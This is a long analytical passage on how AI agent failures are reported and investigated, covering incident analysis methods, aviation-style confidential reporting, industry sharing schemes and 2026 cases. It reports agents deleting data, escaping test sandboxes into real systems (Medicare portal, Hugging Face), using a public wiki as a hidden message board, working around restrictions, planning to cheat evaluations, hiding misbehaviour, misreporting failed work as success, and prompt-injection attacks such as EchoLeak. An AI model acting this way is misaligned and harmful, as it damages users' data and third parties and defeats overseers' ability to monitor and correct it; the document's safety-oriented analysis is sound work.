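Other problems push the estimate up. A researcher may not recognise that two entries describe the same failure, especially if the victim left out the company's name. One list may also group many incidents into a single entry. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* is one entry in the organisation's monitor but covers all of the more than 300 incidents that the Observatory recorded in July, so comparing the lists entry by entry would produce at most one match.

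The comparison between the Observatory and the AI Incident Database nearly provides the necessary data, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe the overlap only as a small fraction, which isn't precise enough for the calculation. If the database contained, say, 1% of the Observatory's incidents, we would estimate that it captures about 1% of all such incidents. That estimate would probably be too high, because a case that spreads on X is more likely to reach a journalist and then the database.

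Comparing two public lists cannot account for failures that had no chance of appearing on either, such as a deletion that nobody notices or that a company keeps secret. At best, the method could estimate the number of failures that people might have published, which is smaller than the number that happened.

### Whether an overall reporting rate exists

Each of the available sources can support a minimum of some kind:

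| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts on X | A minimum number of incidents that people posted, if the scoring is sound | Failures that nobody posted, and the number of sessions |
| Logs that programmers chose to share | A minimum failure rate among those programmers | Failures they didn't notice or object to, and failures among other users |
| Cyera's list | A minimum number of publicly described cases at companies | Cases that companies kept private |
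| Surveys of organisations | The share of respondents who know of at least one incident | How many incidents each had, and whether a vendor heard of them |

Surveys capture some failures that never became public, but they count them crudely. The Cloud Security Alliance's figures, for example, count a company with one incident the same as a company with 200.

A minimum number of failures sets a maximum for the reporting rate. If there were at least 10,000 failures of some kind and a vendor received 100 reports of them, the reporting rate is at most 1%. To calculate such a maximum for agents in general, a researcher would have to apply a failure rate from one source to the number of sessions everywhere, and the result would depend almost entirely on the assumptions.

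The shared logs that Tang and colleagues studied contained 11 episodes of hard-to-reverse damage in 20,574 sessions. At that rate, a million sessions a day would lead to about 17,000 such failures in 32 days, the length of the Observatory's last month. The Observatory found 319 incidents in that month, so at most about 2% of the failures could have led to a post that it counted. The share would be lower because many of the 319 incidents did no lasting damage.

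But the count of 11 episodes depends on a language model's judgment of severity, and a check with another model showed only that such damage occurred in less than 2% of all episodes. At 2%, there would be about 500,000 failures, and at most 0.06% of them could have led to a qualifying post. The figure of a million sessions a day is also invented. With 100,000 sessions and the lower failure rate, the maximum share of failures leading to a post would be 19%. With ten million sessions and the higher rate, it would be 0.006%, about 3,000 times smaller.

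Mengesha and colleagues advise analysts to give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. By that standard, no overall reporting rate for agent failures is defensible. The evidence supports the claim that public lists miss many failures, but not a specific reporting rate such as 1% or 10%.

An overall rate would also be of limited use, because it would combine destroyed databases with misplaced files. It would be more useful for a vendor to measure the reporting rate for one type of failure in its own product. Anthropic, for example, could search a random sample of the Claude Code sessions that users allow it to study, and have reviewers confirm 1,000 cases in which the agent deleted something the user wanted. It could then check in how many of those cases the user had sent feedback about the deletion. If the answer were 12, the reporting rate for such deletions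 would be 1.2% among users who allow their sessions to be studied.

This is essentially how researchers measured under-reporting in hospitals. The result wouldn't apply to customers whose sessions Anthropic doesn't keep. It would also omit deletions that look correct in the transcript, such as the deletion of "exports". Users are less likely to notice those, so the true reporting rate would probably be lower than the estimate.

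## From a report to a lesson others can use

Suppose a user sends Anthropic a one-sentence report, "The agent deleted my folder." The engineer who opens it can't tell what to fix. The user's request may have been ambiguous. The model may have guessed what the folder contained, the harness may have lost an instruction halfway through the session, or a script in the project may have deleted more than its name suggested. Better training might prevent a bad guess, but it wouldn't help if an instruction never reached the model.

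### Sorting the possible causes

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan proposed a method for such cases in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. The method borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes from an individual's slip back to the way an organisation works. For agents, the paper distinguishes system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

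System factors are in place before the user types anything. They include the data, feedback and methods used to train the model, the system prompt, and the code that connects the model to its user and tools. Contextual factors are specific to the task: how the user worded it, which tools the agent had and what information it found. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in the agent's behaviour. The agent may have overlooked or misunderstood something, chosen a poor course of action or carried out a good one badly. In the paper, "cognitive error" is a label for behaviour and does not imply that a model thinks as people do.

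A failure usually has several causes. When the agent deleted the "exports" folder, the immediate cause was a misjudgment, because it mistook a customer's reports for test output. The folder's vague name contributed, and training that rewarded the agent for finishing a job without asking may have contributed too. The programmer could have chosen a clearer name, but only the developer could have changed the training.

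To identify the causes, an investigator needs three kinds of information. Activity logs record the inputs and outputs of each part of the agent, including any reasoning the model produced before acting. System documentation and access provide the exact versions and settings, a list of recent changes, and the ability to run the same system again. Tool information describes what each tool could do, what permissions it had, and its state before and after the agent used it.

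The one-sentence report is compatible with at least nine explanations:

| Possible explanation | Kind of cause | Record that would help decide | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request was ambiguous | Contextual | The user's exact words | The user, and the provider if it keeps sessions |
| The project's own clean-up script removed the folder | Contextual | The script as it stood that day | The user |
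| A web page contained a hidden instruction to delete files | Contextual | The page as the agent received it | The user or provider; the live page may have changed |
| The agent never looked inside the folder | Cognitive | The order of its commands | The user, and the provider if it keeps sessions |
| The agent saw the reports and took them for test output | Cognitive | The results it received and its reasoning before the deletion | The provider; the user may have only part of it |
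| The agent mistyped the folder's location | Cognitive | The exact command and where it ran | The user, and the provider if it keeps sessions |
| The harness shortened a long session and dropped the instruction to keep the folder | System | The text the model received just before the deletion | The harness maker or provider, if either kept it |
| A new model version deletes more readily | System | The list of changes, and repeated runs of both versions | The model developer |
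| Another program deleted the folder | No agent failure | The computer's own file records | The user |

A transcript would settle or narrow most of these questions. It would show how the request was worded, and if the transcript contained no deletion command or script, the engineer could start looking for another program that could have caused the deletion. But it would not show whether the new model version is worse than the old one, since a single deletion could happen either way.

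To check whether a new version of an agent makes a mistake less often, the developer has to recreate the situation and run it many times. Suppose the old version deletes a wrong folder once in every 1,000 clean-ups. If the new version were just as bad, the chance of 3,000 clean-ups without a mistake would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. The developer would therefore need roughly 3,000 faultless runs to be fairly confident of an improvement. It can automate those runs in simulated projects, but only if somebody has described the original project well enough to reproduce the conditions that led to the mistake.

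### Records that nobody kept or shared

Public accounts of agent failures seldom contain this much. IT Brew reports that in the 59 incidents Manifold Security compiled, the companies had not fully revealed 92% of the "core details" of the agents' setup, including the model and its version, the system prompt and the reasoning settings. A reader may learn that an agent destroyed a database but be unable to check whether their own agent uses the same model.

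The evidence inside the companies is often scattered. The practitioners Rao and colleagues consulted cited a lack of information sharing about incidents and the difficulty of logging activity across distributed infrastructure. The harness maker, the model developer or the cloud host may also have already deleted its part of the evidence.

Some of the evidence may belong to a third party. SC Media's *Defend AI together, or fail alone*, a commentary on agent security, points out that an agent may act on an instruction hidden in somebody else's web page. If the owner later changes the page, the investigator can no longer see what the agent read. The commentary therefore advises companies to save copies of the outside pages and files that their agents read.

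*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers and deployers keep complete logs for a limited initial period, and longer if an incident needs investigation. They could also keep logs longer where agents make purchases or do other work in which mistakes are more likely or more serious. An ordinary report would contain a redacted log, and investigators could request the full one. The paper says developers and deployers can't fully apply this to customers with zero data retention.

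A user can improve a report without writing much. OpenAI lets people attach a conversation's ID to their feedback so its staff can find the stored session. In the case of the deleted folder, an engineer would learn far more from an ID, the date and the sentence "it held the only copy of a customer's reports" than from a page of complaint.

### Asking the agent why it did it

Users often ask the agent to explain the failure, and it usually does. Like the PocketOS "confession", its explanation is weak evidence of the cause, and the agent is more likely to apologize when the user asks angrily.

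The following invented example shows how little an engineer should change their mind. Suppose two explanations are equally likely: either the agent carelessly failed to look inside the folder, or the harness had dropped the user's instruction to keep it. The agent now apologises for its carelessness. If it would apologise in 90% of the cases where carelessness was the cause and in 80% of the cases where the harness was at fault, the probability of carelessness becomes

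0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%

The apology moved the estimate by three percentage points. The text the model received just before the deletion would nearly settle the question, because we could check whether it contained the instruction.

Reasoning that the model wrote before acting is better evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning showed a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests. But the paper also cites research showing that such reasoning does not always match how the model reached its answer, and that penalising a model for thoughts about cheating can lead it to hide its misbehaviour. A written plan to delete the folder without checking would therefore be a valuable clue, but its absence would prove little.

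Even a developer with all the records may be left with only a hypothesis about what caused a failure, and an outsider with a single transcript should expect to be less certain still. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it flatter users excessively. The company knew every change it had made and could run both versions, but it wrote only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, "may have played a part" in combination.

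### How far a fix travels

The programmer who lost "exports" can add the line "List a folder's contents before deleting it" to the project's instruction file the same afternoon. The harness passes the text of this file to the model in each session. The line helps only the programmer and any colleagues who share the file, and the model may ignore it, as the agent at PocketOS ignored similar rules.

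The programmer's employer can go further and run agents under an account that can't delete anything outside a scratch folder. This protects the whole staff, whatever commands the model issues. But it also prevents the agent from doing some legitimate cleanup, and it doesn't help other companies.

A harness maker could require confirmation before its agent deletes files that git has no copy of. That would protect everyone who uses the harness, with any model, but how well it worked would depend on whether people read the prompt. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cautions that people may ignore warnings that are too frequent or complicated, and that they tend to trust automated systems without checking them enough. A prompt that appears only for irreplaceable files is more likely to be read than one that appears for every command.

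A connected service can protect its users even from agents its operators don't know about. Railway's 48-hour delay applies whether the request comes from Cursor, a rival product or a person, but it doesn't protect customers of other cloud hosts.

Changes to a model's training reach every harness that adopts the new version, but they are also the hardest to limit to the intended behavior. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes how feedback that rewards a model for refusing malicious requests can make it refuse harmless ones. Similarly, a model trained to be cautious about deletions might ask for confirmation before deleting every temporary file, until its users turn off the confirmations. The change also improves only the developer's own models, though a competitor's may have the same flaw.

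How much others learn also depends on what the company publishes with the fix. Microsoft repaired a flaw called EchoLeak after researchers reported that a malicious email could make its Copilot assistant reveal private data. The repair protected Copilot's customers, but the public notices did not explain how the agent came to obey the email. Other companies whose agents read email therefore learned that the attack existed, but not whether their own defences had the same gap.

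Developers make other changes without explaining why. In September 2024 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude 3.5 Sonnet about how to respond to news from after the model's training. Anthropic publishes these prompts, so anyone could read the new line, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* could offer only a guess about which problem had prompted it. OpenAI's account of the flattering model was more useful to competitors because it included a warning that changes can pass their tests separately and still fail together.

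A silent fix is still much better than none. The customers it protects may not care about the cause, and details of a security flaw can help attackers until everyone has installed the fix. The security reason for silence is much weaker for an accidental deletion, because telling other harness makers that agents misjudge folders by their names helps an attacker very little.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

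American aviation has had a channel for turning individual mistakes into shared lessons since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but the space agency NASA runs it. The FAA had first tried to collect the reports itself, and many pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences. The system works like this:

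1. A pilot who has, say, flown at the wrong altitude sends NASA a description. Air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can report too.
2. Safety analysts read it and may call the pilot to ask for details.
3. NASA returns the part of the form with the pilot's name, stamped with the date, and removes identifying details from the rest.
4. If the FAA learns of the mistake in another way, the stamped slip can spare the pilot a fine or a suspension. The mistake must have been unintentional, the pilot must have reported it within ten days, and the FAA must not have found a violation by the same pilot in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes get no protection, and the FAA may still record the violation.
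5. NASA warns those who can remove the hazard, publishes a newsletter of lessons and opens the anonymised reports to anyone who wants to search them.

AI has parts of such a system. Incident databases are open to the public, and vendors accept private reports, but no established body independent of the vendors has both access to confidential logs and a duty to publish what it learns. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* noted in 2025 that organisations had no secure shared infrastructure for detailed incident data, such as an agent's written reasoning. Removing identities would also be harder than in aviation. A pilot's report is a page or two of prose, while a coding session may contain a customer's name in hundreds of places and source code that alone identifies the company.

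The protection from penalty would be the hardest part to copy. It works for pilots because the FAA both threatens the penalty and can waive it. The programmer who lost "exports" fears the customer and perhaps an employer, and no regulator can promise that they will be forgiving. Such a person would have to be protected by secrecy instead. For companies, a legislature could offer protection closer to the FAA's, for example by barring regulators from using a voluntary report against the company that filed it.

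An agent's user also knows less about a mistake than a pilot does. A pilot can describe what they saw and why they turned the wrong dial, but the user did not take the actions themselves, and the agent's own account is unreliable. A similar reporting system for agents would therefore need logs from the start. Reporting would also be voluntary, as it is in aviation, so nobody could tell from the number of reports how common a mistake is.

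### What AI companies tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has the best-developed information exchange between AI companies. Its members signed a sharing agreement in March 2025, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive only for specified safety and security purposes, such as testing models or improving safeguards. The Forum also set up legal arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

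An ordinary deletion is probably outside the agreement's scope. Its definition of weaknesses mentions flaws that compromise a model's "intended functionality", which could in principle include a tendency to delete the wrong folder. But all its examples are attacks, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data, and the Frontier Model Forum describes the scope as "deliberately narrow". The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* lists material that members have exchanged, and this fits the narrow reading, as it includes security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

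The Forum has a reasonable argument for staying narrow. Too many minor reports would make the useful ones hard to find, and specialists keep using an exchange that gives them what they need. The Forum also holds that near misses and less severe incidents should be shared voluntarily, not through mandatory reports. That would make a channel like its own the natural place to share patterns of small failures, if its members chose to widen it. Even then, many companies that could act on those patterns would be missing, since neither Cursor nor Railway is among the six.

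Governments have concentrated on attacks as well. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, modelled on the ones banks and power companies use to warn each other about hackers, but it does not appear to have opened. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that AI developers and providers of essential services will use to share software vulnerabilities found by advanced AI, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. Engineers from industry and government then decide which to fix first, according to Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. The clearinghouse might cover a flaw in Railway's software, but not an agent's wrong guess about a folder.

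EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that on 12 November a US task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. It adds that the 2015 law encouraging companies to share information about cyber threats was then close to expiring.

Guidance that three US agencies published on 16 October covers failures without an attacker. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, reports that the agencies define a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits of its task or of human oversight without being told to. An agent that uses a key it was never given might fit. But the guidance is voluntary and deals mainly with training and testing, so it offers little help with a deletion on a customer's laptop. The article proposes that every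 report of a near miss state the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it and what followed. Including those five items would improve on most public accounts.

The proposal most like aviation's system came in August from an alliance of over 120 technology organisations led by the chip maker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Organisations would report security incidents and near misses in confidence, analysts would examine everything from the model to the human operators, and no single vendor could control the findings. SAFE could then publish tests and detection rules that others could install. For instance, a harness maker might receive a test project with a misleadingly named folder.

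It is unclear whether SAFE would accept such a case. The draft refers to security incidents, but the Linux Foundation, which presented the plan, also wrote of sharing "AI operational failures". Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told the magazine that near misses would be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. The August announcement invited others to help write the rules, so it is evidence of interest but doesn't show that the exchange is working yet.

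Companies also publish some cases on their own. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing misaligned behaviour and published six examples. In one, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* notes that OpenAI found all six during training or evaluation, and quotes an analyst who called the process internal and voluntary. There are many more cases than these disclosures cover. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*, which relies on Axios reporting, describes a review of problematic actions from both testing and real use, many of them unpublished.

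The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database does include ordinary unauthorised deletions of files and databases, but it had recorded 30 incidents of all kinds since 2022, according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*. So the channels with good access to technical evidence mostly exclude everyday failures, and the collections that accept these failures have few cases and little evidence.

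### Reports that agents file themselves

If users have neither the time nor the knowledge to write a good report, perhaps the agent could write it. Chan and colleagues propose systems for agents to collect and submit information about incidents. They also propose ways to filter out worthless reports and analyse the rest at scale. They note that existing programmes collect reports only from people.

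They are particularly interested in agents that see other agents fail. The company behind one agent cannot see what happens after its output reaches somebody else's agent, and a model that runs on a user's own computer sends its developer nothing. Another agent that interacts with the failing one might notice the damage. In the online shop with the faulty refunds, a second agent could have found and flagged the weakened test in April, a month before someone's mistake made it cost the shop money.

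False alarms are the obvious problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people run a million sessions a day and that a harmful mistake occurs in 100 of them. Agents report 60 of these mistakes, but also raise an alarm in 1% of the sessions where nothing went wrong:

false alarms: 999,900 × 1% = 9,999

share of reports that are genuine: 60 / (60 + 9,999) = 0.6%

If a filter removed 99% of the false alarms and kept 80% of the genuine reports, the recipient would get 48 real cases among about 148. An engineer could review that many reports, but the filter would have removed 12 real cases, in addition to the 40 that the agents missed. Chan and colleagues also foresee attackers flooding the system with false reports to distract regulators from real incidents. They suggest linking each agent to a verified person or company, so that the recipient can trace the source of false reports.

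Missed cases may be harder to deal with, because nobody sees them. In 2026 Anthropic used agents to search 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations for unauthorised access to outside systems, and disclosed three incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the search overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which staff found while gathering material for an outside evaluator. These agents were searching after the event, not reporting as they worked, but they had the records and a specific thing to look for and still missed a case.

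An agent that reports on its own work may also record a failed job as a success, as Advani's tests showed. If it has just reported that it tidied the project successfully, it has no reason to file an incident report. A second agent might do better, but if it runs on the same model, it could easily make the same wrong assumption about a folder called "exports".

Confidentiality also limits the idea, because a company that pays for zero data retention will not want its agent to send anyone accounts of its internal work. An attacker could exploit the feature by planting an instruction to "report an incident" to the attacker's own address, with the customer's data attached. A vendor also has to accept that its product will generate evidence against it. Chan and colleagues expect companies to hesitate out of fear for their reputations, and see confidential reporting, modeled on aviation's, as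 a possible remedy.

A more modest version avoids several of these problems. When the programmer returns after a week and asks where the reports went, the harness could retrieve the old session if it is still on the computer. The agent could then draft an incident report listing the versions, the deletion command, its failure to look inside the folder and the programmer's statement that no other copy existed. The programmer would check the draft, remove the customer's name and decide whether to send it. There would be fewer false alarms because the process would start only when a person had noticed a loss, and the hour of work would shrink to a few minutes. The draft should quote the log and leave out the agent's theory of why the loss happened.

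## Whether developers can learn enough without users' reports

An engineer at Anthropic could reasonably say that the company doesn't need to hear about the "exports" folder. Many people ask Claude Code to clear out old files. If the agent tends to guess what a folder contains, it will guess wrongly again in a session that Anthropic can read, or on the computer of one of Anthropic's own programmers. On this view the missing reports matter little, for four reasons:

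1. Everyone who uses a model uses the same weights, so its failures repeat, and a small sample of sessions will contain most kinds.
2. Developers use agents heavily for their own work, where they hold complete logs and no customer can object to their reading them.
3. Once anyone has seen a failure, the developer can recreate it in tests.
4. A few publicised cases prompt fixes that protect everyone.

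### Failures that repeat across users

Arithmetic supports the argument from repetition. Suppose that an agent deletes something it was explicitly told not to delete in one of every 10,000 sessions, and that its developer runs an automated monitor on a sample of 200,000 sessions. The sample should contain about 20 of these failures. If the monitor detects only a quarter of them, the developer will still find five on average without any reports from users, and the chance that it finds none is below 1%.

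Ordinary friction also shows up often in session records. Tang and colleagues cite an analysis of 6,000 terminal sessions in which users pushed back against the agent's output in 41% of turns. A developer that can read a few thousand such sessions has more complaints than its staff could study, even if no user files a formal report.

Monitoring a sample of sessions is more likely to miss a failure that happens only on certain customers' systems. For example, on an old type of file server, a routine clean-up command might also erase the originals that shortcuts point to. Suppose one customer in 5,000 has such a server, and the agent destroys something in one of every 100 sessions there. If all customers use the agent equally, that is one session in 500,000 overall. The sample of 200,000 sessions would contain 0.4 of these failures on average, and the same monitor would have about a 10% chance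 of finding any. But an affected company that runs 50 sessions a day would lose files every other day on average. If it has zero data retention, its sessions would not be in the sample.

Many failures need both a tendency in the model and a weakness on the customer's side, as the PocketOS deletion did. Optimists point out that Anthropic can train its models to stop and ask when something blocks them, even if it never learns about a particular company's access token. But that training helps only if the model can recognise the danger. The clean-up command looks the same on the old file server as anywhere else, so even a generally careful agent might run it.

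A useful sample must also cover the tools that people use. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, broken constraints made up 49.49% of episodes in terminal tools but 32.26% in code editors, while faulty code made up 8.49% in terminal tools and 22.89% in editors. People may use the two for different work, and the study could not compare models. Even so, a developer that mainly reads sessions from its own terminal tool could get a misleading idea of how its model fails in another company's editor. Misalignment also persisted across neighbouring sessions in the same repository. If something about the project causes this, a developer would learn more from a thousand sessions if each came from a different customer than if they all came from one.

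### Agents at work inside an AI company

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a company can learn from its own use of agents. OpenAI gave limited internal access to a model that can work unsupervised for very long periods, and saw it behave in ways that tests before deployment had not revealed. Earlier models tended to give up when they met a technical restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one case, the model followed a benchmark's instructions to post its results publicly, although OpenAI had told it to post them only in the company's internal chat.

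OpenAI withdrew access and turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and trained the new model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

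This is good evidence that developers can find and correct some failures without hearing from a customer. An agent that forgets an instruction halfway through a long job would annoy users as well as OpenAI's staff. OpenAI also says that when the model improved on tests built from real incidents, it behaved more safely in use. But the company's account does not give the number of sessions, failures or missed actions, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was. The replays were also inexact, because the model does not always attempt the same thing twice and OpenAI could not rebuild every situation perfectly.

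The case is also a reason not to rely on tests alone. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests missed these failures. The failures appeared in real work because it differed from the tests, and customers' work probably differs from OpenAI's. Customers connect agents to old accounting systems, shared drives and scripts that former colleagues wrote, and many customers know less about agents than the developers do.

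### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that a developer's staff run ten million agent sessions and no agent destroys a live database. Statisticians have a simple way to work out how reassuring this is, called the rule of three. If a failure has probability p in each session, the chance of seeing none in n independent sessions is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

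(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With ten million sessions, the true rate could be as high as three in ten million. Over a billion user sessions, that would mean

1,000,000,000 × 3 / 10,000,000 = 300 destroyed databases

The real number might be 20 or zero, but the clean record can't rule out 300.

Even this limit assumes that the developer would have noticed every failure. If it notices only one in five, the limit rises to 1,500. This makes little difference for a destroyed database, because somebody would soon notice the loss. But the developer might notice fewer than one in five cases where an agent weakened a test or switched off a security setting.

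The developer's systems also have to be like its users' systems. If 1% of the billion user sessions involve a kind of old system that the developer doesn't have, and agents destroy a database in one of every 10,000 of those sessions, users lose 1,000 databases. No failure of this kind would appear in the developer's own records, no matter how many sessions its staff ran.

One model's record may not apply to the next. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a review of several of the year's incidents by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes that OpenAI's long-running model had exploited an old weakness in its test environment. Earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up, so thousands of uneventful sessions with them would have given false reassurance about the new model.

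### Logs that nobody had searched

A company with complete logs can still miss the failures recorded in them. Several cases from 2026 are good evidence of this because the agents were working in the developers' own training and evaluation, where no customer's contract stopped staff from reading the logs.

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI model was researching government spending on medicines. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI intended its models to answer such questions from published statistics. This model found a way to run commands on the server behind Australia's Medicare statistics portal and read files that were not public.

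Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review that covered "billions" of runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that operates the portal, on 10 September. The email went to an address for public tip-offs, where nobody noticed it until the next afternoon. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days between the first access and the email. The prime minister announced the breach two weeks later, and OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

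*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a similar problem in exercises that Anthropic ran with a contractor, Irregular. Claude had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. Claude was told there was no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left one open. In six runs, three models reached real systems and gained access to three organisations unconnected to the exercise.

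In the third case, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, on 9 July, according to Fortune (2026), and Hugging Face detected them itself. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), in which state attorneys general ask for OpenAI's records, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice for a week.

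| Case | Event | Developer found it | Affected organisation learned of it | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Email sent 10 September | 24 September, Australian time |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Earliest in April | 23–24 July | Notified from 27 July | 30 July |
| Hugging Face | Entry on 9 July | By 21 July | Detected it itself by 16 July | 16 July |

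Hugging Face's discovery led to the other two. OpenAI began to review its older runs because of it, and Anthropic started a search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI took responsibility. Anthropic found all three incidents by the next day. Evidence of the earliest had been in its records since April, so the delay came from not looking. Anthropic more or less concedes this, writing that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly and that real-time monitoring would have helped.

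A small sample would probably not have been enough. Of the 141,006 runs Anthropic examined, six reached other organisations' systems, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have had to read roughly 55,000 to have a 95% chance. Even in the full search, Anthropic overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident.

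A developer can search all its records, but doing so is expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records, using around 7,000 specialised processors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) says the review goes back to November 2025. A report that identifies the session where a failure occurred makes such a search unnecessary for that failure.

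A developer that finds the right record may still describe it incorrectly. In its first email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials at Services Australia. In a later statement, according to IT-Online, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI presumably learned more between the two, even though it had held the logs since June.

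### What these cases do not show

None of this proves that more reports from victims would have worked better. The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed the intrusions. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the Australian inquiry that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered if the company had not sent its email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had missed the breach. In these cases the developers' logs were the best, and perhaps only, source of evidence.

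An outsider can also detect part of a failure without tracing it to its source. During one of Anthropic's exercises, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. But Anthropic seems to have learned of it only from its own review in July.

Outsiders did better in another case. In September, Fortune (2026) described a report by the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, which found that OpenAI's agents had used a nearly dormant German programming wiki as a message board for about two months. The agents made more than 15,000 edits, and roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The wiki's moderators had begun deleting the pages in June. The researchers could read the evidence because it was on a public website,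 but an agent's work on a programmer's laptop leaves no such public record.

Developers can also learn little from these cases about how often agents fail on customers' systems. Anthropic had asked its models to break into something and told them that their surroundings were simulated. The OpenAI model at the Medicare portal lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products. The Institute for Security and Technology found that in every incident it examined, some safety classifiers were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had a route to the internet. An ordinary coding session may meet only the last of these conditions.

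Failures on customers' systems are harder to find in one respect, though, because developers may delete the records sooner. OpenAI could find the Medicare breach about eight weeks after it happened because the June records still existed. Anthropic normally deletes a business customer's Claude Code sessions after 30 days. If an agent had made a comparable mistake in one of those sessions in June, a search that began in August would have found nothing.

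Developers have since changed how they watch their own agents, so future delays may be shorter than those of 2026. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors tests in real time and that an alarm goes off when a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. According to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, he said the changes allowed the company to notify New South Wales of another breach within 48 hours. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* dates a newly disclosed breach of a New South Wales website to June. If this is the same breach, the 48 hours ran from OpenAI's discovery of an intrusion that was more than three months old.

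### Publicised failures and later ones

Publicity does lead to fixes. Replit and Railway each announced changes within days of a single customer's public complaint. It is less clear whether such fixes prevent similar failures elsewhere.

In late July 2026, three months after the PocketOS deletion, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the live database of a personal website. The Russian security site SecurityLab retells the steps in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (2026):

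1. The developer connected the agent directly to the live database, which the cloud host Supabase ran, and let it execute commands on its own.
2. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing the structure of databases, to compare two versions of that structure.
3. The comparison needs a "shadow" database, a disposable one that Prisma empties and rebuilds. The agent named the live database as the shadow.
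4. Prisma reset all 22 tables, using an outdated set of instructions. Two tables vanished completely because those instructions did not mention them.

Backups and other sources preserved most of the data. The account depends on the developer's own post, so we can't be sure of every detail.

Neither of the earlier fixes would have prevented this, because Railway's delay and Replit's separation of live and test databases each apply only on that company's own platform. Training a model to ask before it deletes anything might not have helped either, because the agent ran a command meant for making comparisons. The agent did stop afterwards and tell the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame, whereas Replit's agent had wrongly told its user that he could not undo the damage. The difference is welcome, but two cases are too few to show a trend.

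Failures can recur even when developers have learned from earlier ones, since wider use can produce more deletions while each session becomes safer. To show that a fix lasted, a developer would have to publish how often the same kind of failure happened per session before and after it. The closest evidence comes from Tang and colleagues, who found that episodes per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. This suggests that developers are learning from something, but the finding depends on what users noticed and doesn't show whether developers learned from logs, tests or complaints.

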